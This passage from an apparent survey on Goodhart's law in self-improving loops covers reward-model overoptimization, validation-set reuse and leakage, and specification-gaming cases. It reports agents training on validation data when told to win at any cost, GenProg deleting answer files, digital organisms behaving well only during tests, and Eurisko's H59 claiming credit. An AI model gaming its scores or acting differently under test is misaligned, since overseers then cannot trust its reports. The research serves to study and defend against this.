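Quality recovers in the largest searches because every candidate with the bug gains the same ten points, so selection among them again favors quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with a log-normal error, but could not prove it. The error in the rare-bug example still has a normal tail far enough out, and expected quality grows without limit as the search grows. A theorem about the limit would therefore not reveal a problem. But it takes ten million candidates to get back to the quality of 2.7 that a bug-free score gives with 10,000.

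Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general result for answers that are either right or wrong. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the top-scoring one is right converges to the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. A score that is accurate nearly everywhere can still fail if few of the answers in that small region are right. For a test that only accepts or rejects, the limit is the share of right answers among all accepted ones.

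Programming tests have bugs of this kind. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let language models retry coding problems until a solution passed the ordinary tests, then checked that solution against a much fuller set. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often, so in many cases a weak model could not match a strong model's single attempt, however many times it retried. When a wrong solution carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

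### Overoptimization curves since 2022

The classic measurements of a peak in true performance come from Gao and colleagues. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by this *gold* model. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers against a proxy and used the gold score to measure "true" quality. The optimization method was either *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, or reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

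They measured optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. The gold score R fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects the early gain and b how quickly the proxy stops being useful. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Past each peak, the curve falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000.

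Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance, which is mildly reassuring for systems that grow more capable.

Normally distributed, independent noise can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the peak to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed error is another possible cause. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for heavy tails in two other reward models and found that the rewards mostly appeared light-tailed. They also proved that with a heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. Penalizing KL divergence, a common safeguard, would not prevent this.

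Besides warning about models that can manipulate the evaluator, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model is only a stand-in for human judges, so the experiment can't capture any gap between what people choose and what they want.

Later work confirms the general pattern for a fixed reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes true performance as improving at first and then often declining. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, degrade similarly.

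*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, where Gao and colleagues had not found a clean one. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log N), where K is the allowed KL divergence and N is the number of comparisons. Once K reaches roughly log N, more optimization gains nothing without more data. Adding data also helps slowly, as going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log N by only 40%. The paper's experiments over that range fit the rule well, but a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

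Gao and colleagues had only calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh judgments. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such retraining over four rounds with small models and a simulated judge. At high KL divergence, the gold score fell below zero in round one but stayed positive by round four. Improvement slowed after round three, and some overoptimization remained.

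That success depended on restarting from the original model each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, as an improvement loop normally would, the model did not recover from early overoptimization. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four, even with a retrained proxy.

### When a loop changes its own candidates

The tail theorems hold the distribution of candidates fixed and raise the bar, but in a loop each winner changes that distribution.

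Take the earlier loop with 100 variants per round, and suppose that in the first round one variant in 1,000 has the ten-point bug. Over 100 rounds the loop tests 10,000 variants and almost certainly meets it. What follows depends on inheritance:

- If there is only one such bug and all descendants inherit it, the loop loses only about one round, as in the adversarial example.
- If new ten-point bugs keep appearing in one variant in 1,000, the average gain per round falls from 1.8 to 1.6. This is a tax of about 9%.
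- A version with the bug might instead produce new exploits in one variant in ten. If each raises the score by ten but replaces working code and costs two points of quality, the winner nearly always comes from about ten exploiting variants. Quality then changes by 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 per round, a reversal.

All three loops have the same error distribution in round one, so no theorem about that distribution can distinguish them, and neither can a very accurate test of the first 100 variants.

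A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set may be a poor guide to how well it trains a model whose outputs keep changing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, with a larger fixed model as the gold standard. On human-written stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once. The judges then trained story-writing models on those models' own new stories, and in seven of eight matched settings the less accurate kind of judge produced the higher peak gold rating. With mid-sized models, the writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end, while the other peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model had learned from votes on human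 stories, so it may not judge machine-written ones well.

A system can also change the world it operates in. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows, and scored 100,000 settings with a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best setting reached 56,539 on the goal, but the setting with the highest measured score reached only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, not compelling.

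In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a case closer to self-improvement, in which an agent becomes very capable while its proxy stays the same. They assume that the true values of different outcomes are independent, that most outcomes are nearly worthless and that any particular outcome is rarely attainable. Under these assumptions, avoiding catastrophe under full optimization takes an impractical amount of information about what people want, because the proxy must rank many safe alternatives in case the first ones are unattainable. They also prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the optimization is weak enough. Real outcomes resemble one another, so their values may not be independent, and the paper covers this only in a simplified extension. The theorem also doesn't cover developers who replace the proxy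 as the agent improves.

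## How quickly a reused test set loses its value

Test tasks are expensive to write and run, so most improvement loops score every round on the same validation set. This is *adaptive reuse* if earlier scores shape later variants. Each score carries a little information about the particular tasks in the set, so later variants can fit those tasks instead of the general problem. The selection luck in the earlier examples would occur even if the loop chose all its variants in advance. Adaptive reuse adds another error that, in the worst case, grows much faster than the error from selection luck.

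### Combining lucky guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how much information about hidden answers can leak through scores. In the attack, a contestant in a machine learning competition has to label 4,000 hidden items yes or no, and learns only the percentage correct for each submission. The contestant submits random labels many times, discards every submission that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest for each item. Each remaining submission matches the hidden answers about 50.6% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

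| Random submissions | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% | 50% |

With k submissions and n test items, the inflation from picking the best single guess grows roughly as √(log k / n), while the inflation from the vote grows as √(k/n) until it nears its ceiling. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, conclude that in the worst case a test set could be essentially useless once k exceeds n.

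This kind of overfitting can happen without an attacker. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst working with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both a training set and a second set of 10,000 examples, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the second set, although random labels limit any classifier's true accuracy to 50%. One round of feedback was enough because it revealed thousands of correlations at once.

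### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt address this by releasing less information. Their *Ladder* compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the contestant learns only that the submission fell short. Random guesses then reveal very little, because each new record makes the next one less likely.

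With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the published best score is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples, so the bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. But halving the bound takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with four times in ordinary sampling, and contestants don't get accurate scores for submissions that don't set a record. Some published improvements may also not be real, because a submission can clear the margin by luck.

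When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on the competition site Kaggle, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, though that contest had little overfitting anyway. They suggest that one reason reuse often does little harm is that people who check only whether their latest submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. A loop that keeps only winning variants does something similar, but much more information about the test set can leak if the program that writes the next variant also receives exact scores or logs of individual tests.

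*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a practical attack that badly biases the Ladder, and adds randomness to resist it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs more data to reach a given accuracy when a contestant holds more accounts. Loops that run several searches on one validation set and pool the results may have the same problem.

### Counting the possible histories

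The proof behind the Ladder works by counting how many different sequences of feedback a contestant could receive. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the same idea to research agents, programs in which a language model designs and runs machine learning experiments. The argument has three steps:

1. Take one model that nobody chose by looking at the validation set, which has n examples, each scored between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the model's validation score misses its true score by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
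2. Suppose the search can end only in one of M models, each fixed by a description from a list that does not depend on the validation set. The chance that any of the M scores misses by more than ε is at most M times as large, or 2M·exp(−2nε²).
3. Set this equal to δ, the chance of failure we are willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all M scores are accurate to within ε at the same time, so this accuracy holds however the search picks among them. Each extra bit of description doubles M but adds only about 0.69 to the logarithm.

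Dwork and colleagues used this *description-length* argument in 2015, and Arora and Zhang later applied it to well-known image classifiers. A neural network has millions of weights, but an expert can retrain it from a short recipe. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knows everything published before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. They estimated that this expert could rebuild the classifier ResNet-152 from a description of 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how one counts. Its measured error was 4.5% on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. The bound puts its true error below 7.4% for the shortest description and below 9.5% for the longest.

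Bertran and colleagues simplify the Ladder so that it returns a single bit, telling the agent whether its latest model beat the best so far. In their main example, the agent may ask up to 50 times and must stop after seven improvements. The validation set has 5,000 examples, and the total chance of failure is 5%, divided equally among the seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, which gives 13,983,816 possible histories. The bound for the seventh is therefore

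√(ln(2 × 13,983,816 × 7/0.05) / 10,000) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

| Improvement | Possible histories | Error bound (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2.4 |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Allowing for 14 million possible histories only doubles the bound. If the agent saw exact scores instead, each score could take 5,001 values, so 49 earlier scores would allow 5,001⁴⁹ histories. The same formula would then give a bound of about 20 points on the error, though the actual error could be far smaller.

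In this formula, an accepted variant raises the bound much more than a rejected one. With 500 queries, the bound is 6.0 points for seven improvements and about 14 for 70. This is awkward for a self-improving agent, which is meant to collect as many improvements as it can. Its developers must also set the maximum numbers of queries and improvements before the run, because choosing them afterwards would invalidate the guarantee.

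### Passing the strategy to a fresh agent

The bound helps only if good strategies have short descriptions. Researchers have reused some benchmarks for years with less damage than the worst case allows, and Bertran and colleagues suspect that short descriptions are the reason. They tested the idea on eight datasets, covering census records, synthetic gene data, film-review sentiment, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling and a reward model.

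An *explorer* agent edited a training script, trained a model, received its exact validation score and repeated this for up to several hundred iterations. After each new best score, a second agent read the record of the run and condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (word fragments). A third agent, the *reproducer*, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code. All three agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, so a short prompt could refer to a lot of knowledge they shared. One prompt just named a standard text model and listed its training settings.

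The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The count was the same for both prompt lengths, and all three failures were on image classification. With a blank prompt, reproducers on six of the datasets performed only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. In a separate test, compressing a language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-default choices to 16 tokens did not reduce performance, but compressing it to eight reduced performance sharply.

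The 5% criterion is loose. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, it allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, so it could miss a modest amount of overfitting. The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close together on all eight datasets, which is better evidence that they did not overfit.

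In the second experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer only the one-bit feedback. On all eight datasets, with three runs each, its performance on held-out data matched or slightly beat that of the explorer given exact scores. The useful signal was apparently coarse, such as whether one type of model clearly beats another. Exact scores might matter more in a mature loop that works through many small changes.

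This experiment also provides usable guarantees. For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues used a version of the bound that is tighter because accuracy near 0% or 100% varies less between samples. The 95% intervals extended 0.6 to 2.5 points from the measured score, and the actual gaps between validation and held-out scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. Some later models' intervals did not overlap with those of earlier models, which certifies real progress. However, the guarantee covers only runs with at most seven improvements, and self-improving agents may need many more.

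### Agents told to win at all costs

If a gain depends on the particular validation examples, a short prompt shouldn't be enough to pass it on. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximize the validation score by any means and let them open the validation files. For five tasks they also used smaller validation sets, such as 200 images instead of 5,000, and for two of these tasks they added wrong labels.

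On every dataset, the agents trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 and at six of the other 64. The method therefore detected every case of overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

The low false-alarm rate is more informative than the perfect detection rate, because it shows that the prompts usually preserved real gains. Perfect detection was easier to achieve, since a reproducer that only matches the explorer's held-out result will fall roughly 10% short of an inflated validation score, twice the threshold for an alarm. The test involved crude overfitting, in which agents trained directly on the examples, so it doesn't show that compression would detect a bias of one or two points that built up through hundreds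 of ordinary scores.

### What reuse costs a loop

Experiments with loops suggest that reuse lets in many bad changes but doesn't necessarily harm the final result much. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover. The loop reused one validation set for 200 rounds and accepted the change with the largest apparent gain. Over 30 runs with 2,000 validation examples, about 19% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Yet the final program was 7.04 points better than the original on held-out data, compared with 7.47 on the validation set. This is a tax, as defined earlier, of about 6%. With 10,000 examples, the tax was about 2%.

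Sun and colleagues also built a stricter gate, REUSE, which returns only its decisions and requires enough evidence to cover every possible history of decisions. With 2,000 examples, it accepted 3.2 changes per run instead of 13.0, none of them false, and the true gain was almost the same, at 7.02 points. A simpler correction, which accounted for the number of tests but not for adaptive reuse, also accepted no false improvements, but its gain was only 2.35 points. The false improvements in the ordinary loop may therefore have come mostly from luck.

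Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found more damage in agents that edited their own harness. On two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, a gate that accepted any higher score let in inferior changes 46% of the time, and the largest drop in performance during a run averaged about 5 points. Their statistical gate reduced these figures to 2.8% and 0.05 points, and had the highest average final gain of the methods they compared. Its guarantee assumes that reuse inflates scores by no more than an amount the user chooses, and luck and leakage are hard to separate here too.

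In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) used 36,000 models to measure how much luck alone inflates scores when training settings are chosen on the test set. They drew the settings at random, so earlier scores couldn't influence which settings were tried later. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and it barely changed the ranking of models. This suggests that selecting from about 30 candidates on the test set does little harm, but the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent learns from its scores.

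A strict guarantee becomes harder to satisfy as a run continues. Suppose the current version and a proposed change give different results on 10% of tasks, the validation set has 2,000 tasks, and the permitted chance of any false acceptance is 5%. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a change must be about 2.7 points better for REUSE to detect it reliably in the first round, and about 6.3 points better in round 200, after three acceptances. Sun and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable for a broad class of gates. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count of histories to decide how large a coding agent's validation set must be.

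Later improvements are often smaller, so a strict gate with a fixed validation set may eventually reject nearly every change. The loop would then stall because the validation set was too small to detect the improvements, even if the score still tracked the goal perfectly. More examples from the same source would let it continue.

### Errors that a fresh sample shares

The description-length bound assumes that information about the validation set can reach the final model only through the channel being counted. This assumption fails if a language model saw the test questions during its original training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. A short prompt that cues such a benchmark could let the model use thousands of memorized answers, which the prompt's token count would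 not reflect.

Bertran and colleagues doubt that memorized answers explain their results, because their explorers improved gradually instead of starting at their best, and reproduction failed when the prompt became too short. They also banned pretrained models on ImageNet. They accept that data collected after the language model's training would allow a more direct test.

Even without leakage, the bound covers only *sampling error*, the difference between the score on n examples and the score on unlimited examples from the same distribution. It doesn't cover the difference between that score and what the designers want. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses this second problem as *construct validity*, or whether a benchmark measures what people take it to measure. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that researchers may build models that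 exploit accidental patterns in a benchmark's data. Those models will also do well on a held-out set that contains the same patterns.

The earlier instruction for the chatbot to write 800 words exploits the scoring rule and earns points on new prompts too. It fits easily into 32 tokens, so a fresh agent could reproduce the gain. In the experiment with aggressive prompts, the exploits failed to transfer because they relied on files that the reproducer did not have. An exploit of the scoring rule needs no such files, and it can pass both the bound and the compression test without making the chatbot more useful.

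## Exploits found by artificial evolution and early self-modifying programs

Researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection found exploits of their scoring rules decades before language models could write code. In *digital evolution*, a computer copies a population of designs with random changes, scores each copy with a *fitness function* (the proxy), and breeds from the best. Most of these systems keep the search procedure fixed, so they are simpler than self-improving systems and it is easier to see what went wrong.

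The stories used to circulate mainly by word of mouth. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for them on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, with the original researchers as co-authors. Of the 27 titled entries, 11 are about badly chosen measures, bugs and disabled parts that the search got around. The rest describe ingenious solutions and parallels with biology. These numbers don't show how often exploits occur, because the organizers wanted surprising stories and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Published papers are biased in the other direction because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, they usually report only the final successful experiment and rarely mention the measures that failed along the way.

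Most of the exploits fit Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, several fit the extremal one, and one comes close to the adversarial one. None clearly fits the regressional variant, probably because a design that wins by luck and then does worse on a retest isn't interesting enough to report.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published a system that evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with a small network of artificial neurons driving the joints. A typical population had 300 creatures, a fifth of which survived each generation. To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The first results were tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some turned a somersault on the way down, which carried them further.

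Taller bodies can score higher on this measure by falling over. If a rigid pole ten metres tall topples, its centre moves about five metres, which averages half a metre per second over the test. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, and neither needs legs or control. This is a causal failure, because speed normally comes from walking and these bodies got it by falling.

Sims repaired the test by first running each simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so tall creatures had already fallen before scoring began. Later runs produced creatures that shuffled, hopped, crawled on legs or pulled themselves along like inchworms. The exploit remained a risk when Sims later had pairs of creatures compete for a cube. He again let their bodies settle first, and he made taller creatures start further back so that they could not simply fall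 onto the cube.

Peter Krcah ran into the same problem twice when evolving creatures to jump. The first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing.

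Some scores rose almost tenfold. The creatures with these scores had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Since the foot was the block being measured, they scored well without jumping.

Sims measured jumping by the greatest height reached by whichever part of the body was lowest at that moment. Either trick would have scored very little on this measure, but it didn't protect against faults in the simulator. Some of Sims's creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed the code, ordinary jumpers evolved. Lehman and colleagues report no third measure for Krcah's creatures.

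### Passing the tests without fixing the program

GenProg, a 2009 system, mutates a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Its fitness function is the number of tests passed, which makes it the most similar of these cases to a modern coding agent.

When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although they were plainly broken. One variant had deleted the answer files, and the tests gave full marks when a file was missing. This exploit was unusually destructive because it raised every variant's score, so the fitness function no longer distinguished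 between variants.

In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, gives more examples. With only five tests to pass, GenProg dealt with a security hole in a small web server's POST function, which lets browsers send it data, by removing the function. After the developers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. More tests also led to a better repair of the sorting program. In a third case, two pieces of testing software encoded a result differently, and a program that always crashed counted as passing. Weimer recommends asking beforehand whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. This takes little effort, but it catches only the kinds of exploit that someone has thought of.

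Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly improved programs in all their GenProg cases. A more systematic check was much less favourable. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, had reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the reported patches from GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the patches gave wrong outputs even on the tests they had supposedly passed, because the evaluation software contained errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality, and it produced at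 least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems.

This is the closest thing to a base rate in the literature on these early systems, and it covers only one family of them. It also shows that published successes can contain exploits their developers missed.

Deleting functionality is sometimes acceptable. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, describes a simulated web server whose automatic patch closed a security hole but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. They tested the patched server on 12,000 recorded requests, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. If the hole is dangerous and no programmer is available, an operator might reasonably want that patch. Whether GenProg is gaming its tests therefore depends partly on what its users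 need, which the tests don't record.

### Organisms that "played dead"

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, become robust to harmful mutations. The organisms could copy faster if they performed certain computing tasks. Natural selection favored faster copying, which would have confused the results, so Ofria tried to select against it. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a time and then began to rise.

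The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms copied slowly in the test but quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the normal environment.

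More testing would have reduced this problem without removing it. If the system had tested each mutant ten times and eliminated any that performed the task even once, only about one in 1,000 of these organisms would have passed. But an organism that performed the task one time in ten would still have passed 35% of the time, though its speed advantage would have been smaller.

Ofria's third attempt worked. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so it no longer had to rely on an organism's behavior in one isolated test.

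This resembles adversarial Goodhart because the experimenter selected for slow copying while the organisms' environment favored fast copying, although none of the organisms had a goal or a model of the test. As earlier sections discussed, a capable program might recognize a test and behave well only then. Ofria's result suggests that a program doesn't need to be capable to behave well only during tests. In the second attempt, Ofria also made the test resemble real use, as is usually advised, but this was not enough.

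### Leaving the range of a simulator

William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The fitness function was the energy estimate from the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The model assigned this a very low energy, presumably because nobody had needed it to handle such an arrangement.

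The physicists patched the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. The next run again found arrangements with very low energy, and these violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

This is an extremal failure, and Sims's swimming creatures exposed a similar weakness. The simulator calculated motion well at ordinary speeds, but its errors accumulated at high speeds. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and sped through the water. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims's web page about the project, mentions a video of outtakes that shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

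Lehman and colleagues describe several other cases. The variant given here is the one that seems to fit best.

| Intended result | What the search produced | What happened next | Variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A soft robot that moves across the ground | Tiny bodies, which the simulator handled in coarse time steps, so that they sank into the ground and its corrections pushed them along | Researchers changed the simulator and set a larger minimum size | Extremal |
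| Gentle braking for a plane landing on a ship | A force so large that the computer's stored value rolled over to zero | No repair reported, but the case inspired work on finding software bugs by evolution | Extremal |
| A good set of lenses | A design with one lens more than 20 metres thick | No repair reported | Extremal |
| A map of rock layers inferred from echoes | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that matched the echoes | An expert rejected the maps | Extremal |
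| A network that learns which foods are poisonous | A network that ignored the food and alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always alternated | Researchers randomized the order | Causal |
| Game robots that walk around walls | Robots that wiggled up the walls | Developers fixed the game engine, and the robots walked around | Causal |
| A player that completes levels of the game Q\*bert | A player that triggered a bug after level one and scored nearly a million points, against a previous record of about 24,000 | No repair reported | Causal |

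### What followed the repairs

By a rough count, seven of the stories about exploits end with a successful repair, though the one for Ofria's organisms took three attempts. Two stories, Krcah's jumpers and the carbon model, include only a failed repair, and six mention no repair.

One plausible explanation is that a search tends to find whichever high-scoring design is easiest to reach. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. When a repair removes one loophole, the next run finds whatever is now easiest. The intended behaviour appears once no easier way to score well is left. Falling over was apparently the main shortcut to speed in Sims's land creatures, so one repair was enough. The physicists stopped after two failures, so it is unknown whether the carbon model had a few more flaws of this kind or hundreds.

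A repair also depends on someone noticing the exploit. It is easy to see when a creature is falling over instead of walking. Ofria knew that copying rates should have stayed flat, so he recognized the problem when they rose. GenProg's patches were harder to judge, because a patch that deletes a feature can look like a fix until someone needs that feature. Lehman and colleagues could collect only exploits that researchers had recognized, so their collection probably makes repair look easier than it is.

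In these experiments, people made the repairs, and the search procedure usually could not access the fitness function's code. The variant that deleted its answer files shows what can happen without that separation.

### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes an early program designed without the separation. Eurisko looked for useful concepts in fields such as set theory and chip design, and for better *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, for finding them. One heuristic was to try generalizing operations that had often succeeded. Heuristics could act on other heuristics, so Eurisko could improve part of its own method of improvement. For example, after one attempt to generalize a rule failed, it wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, tried them out and kept two.

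Each item in Eurisko had a *Worth* between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been. When several heuristics applied to a task, a higher Worth counted in a heuristic's favour. Each concept also had a creator field, which recorded where it came from. The journalist George Johnson explains in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* that these fields all held Lenat's name at first, but gradually more of them held the names of heuristics.

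One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, soon had almost the highest Worth possible. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is a very pure example of causal Goodhart. Credit for a discovery was a reasonable sign of a useful heuristic until one heuristic began writing directly to the credit list. The error could also affect the search, since H59's inflated Worth would help it run in place of better rules.

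A repair like Sims's would not have been secure, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any new safeguard. Lenat found this type of exploit particularly hard to prevent. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it, and he doesn't report that the exploit came back.

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. It was machine-made itself, and by luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted. It had not gamed any score, but if Eurisko had deleted the heuristics in a different order, the program might have thrown away much of what it had learned.

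### A tournament that changed its rules

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game whose players design fleets of spaceships under well over a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko ran simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into new design rules. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with powerful guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet won the American national tournament in 1981.

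Many of Eurisko's ideas were loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. Lenat accepted that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design, but he didn't mind because the aim was to win the tournament. The score and the goal were the same, so exploiting loopholes, which had ruined other experiments, helped this one succeed.

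The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and closed most of the loopholes. Eurisko won again, with fast ships that had no armour. Many of its specific designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general rules about the game still worked, so it did not have to start its search over. One was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme, and it quickly led to a key ship in the new fleet. A loop that keeps general knowledge about finding loopholes may find the next one sooner, so repeated patching is less reassuring for such a loop than for Sims's creatures.

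Lenat supervised this loop, however. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded those that seemed good. He credited the 1981 win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. He may have removed other rules like H59 before they did any damage, but there is no run without his reviews for comparison.

### When the search changes itself

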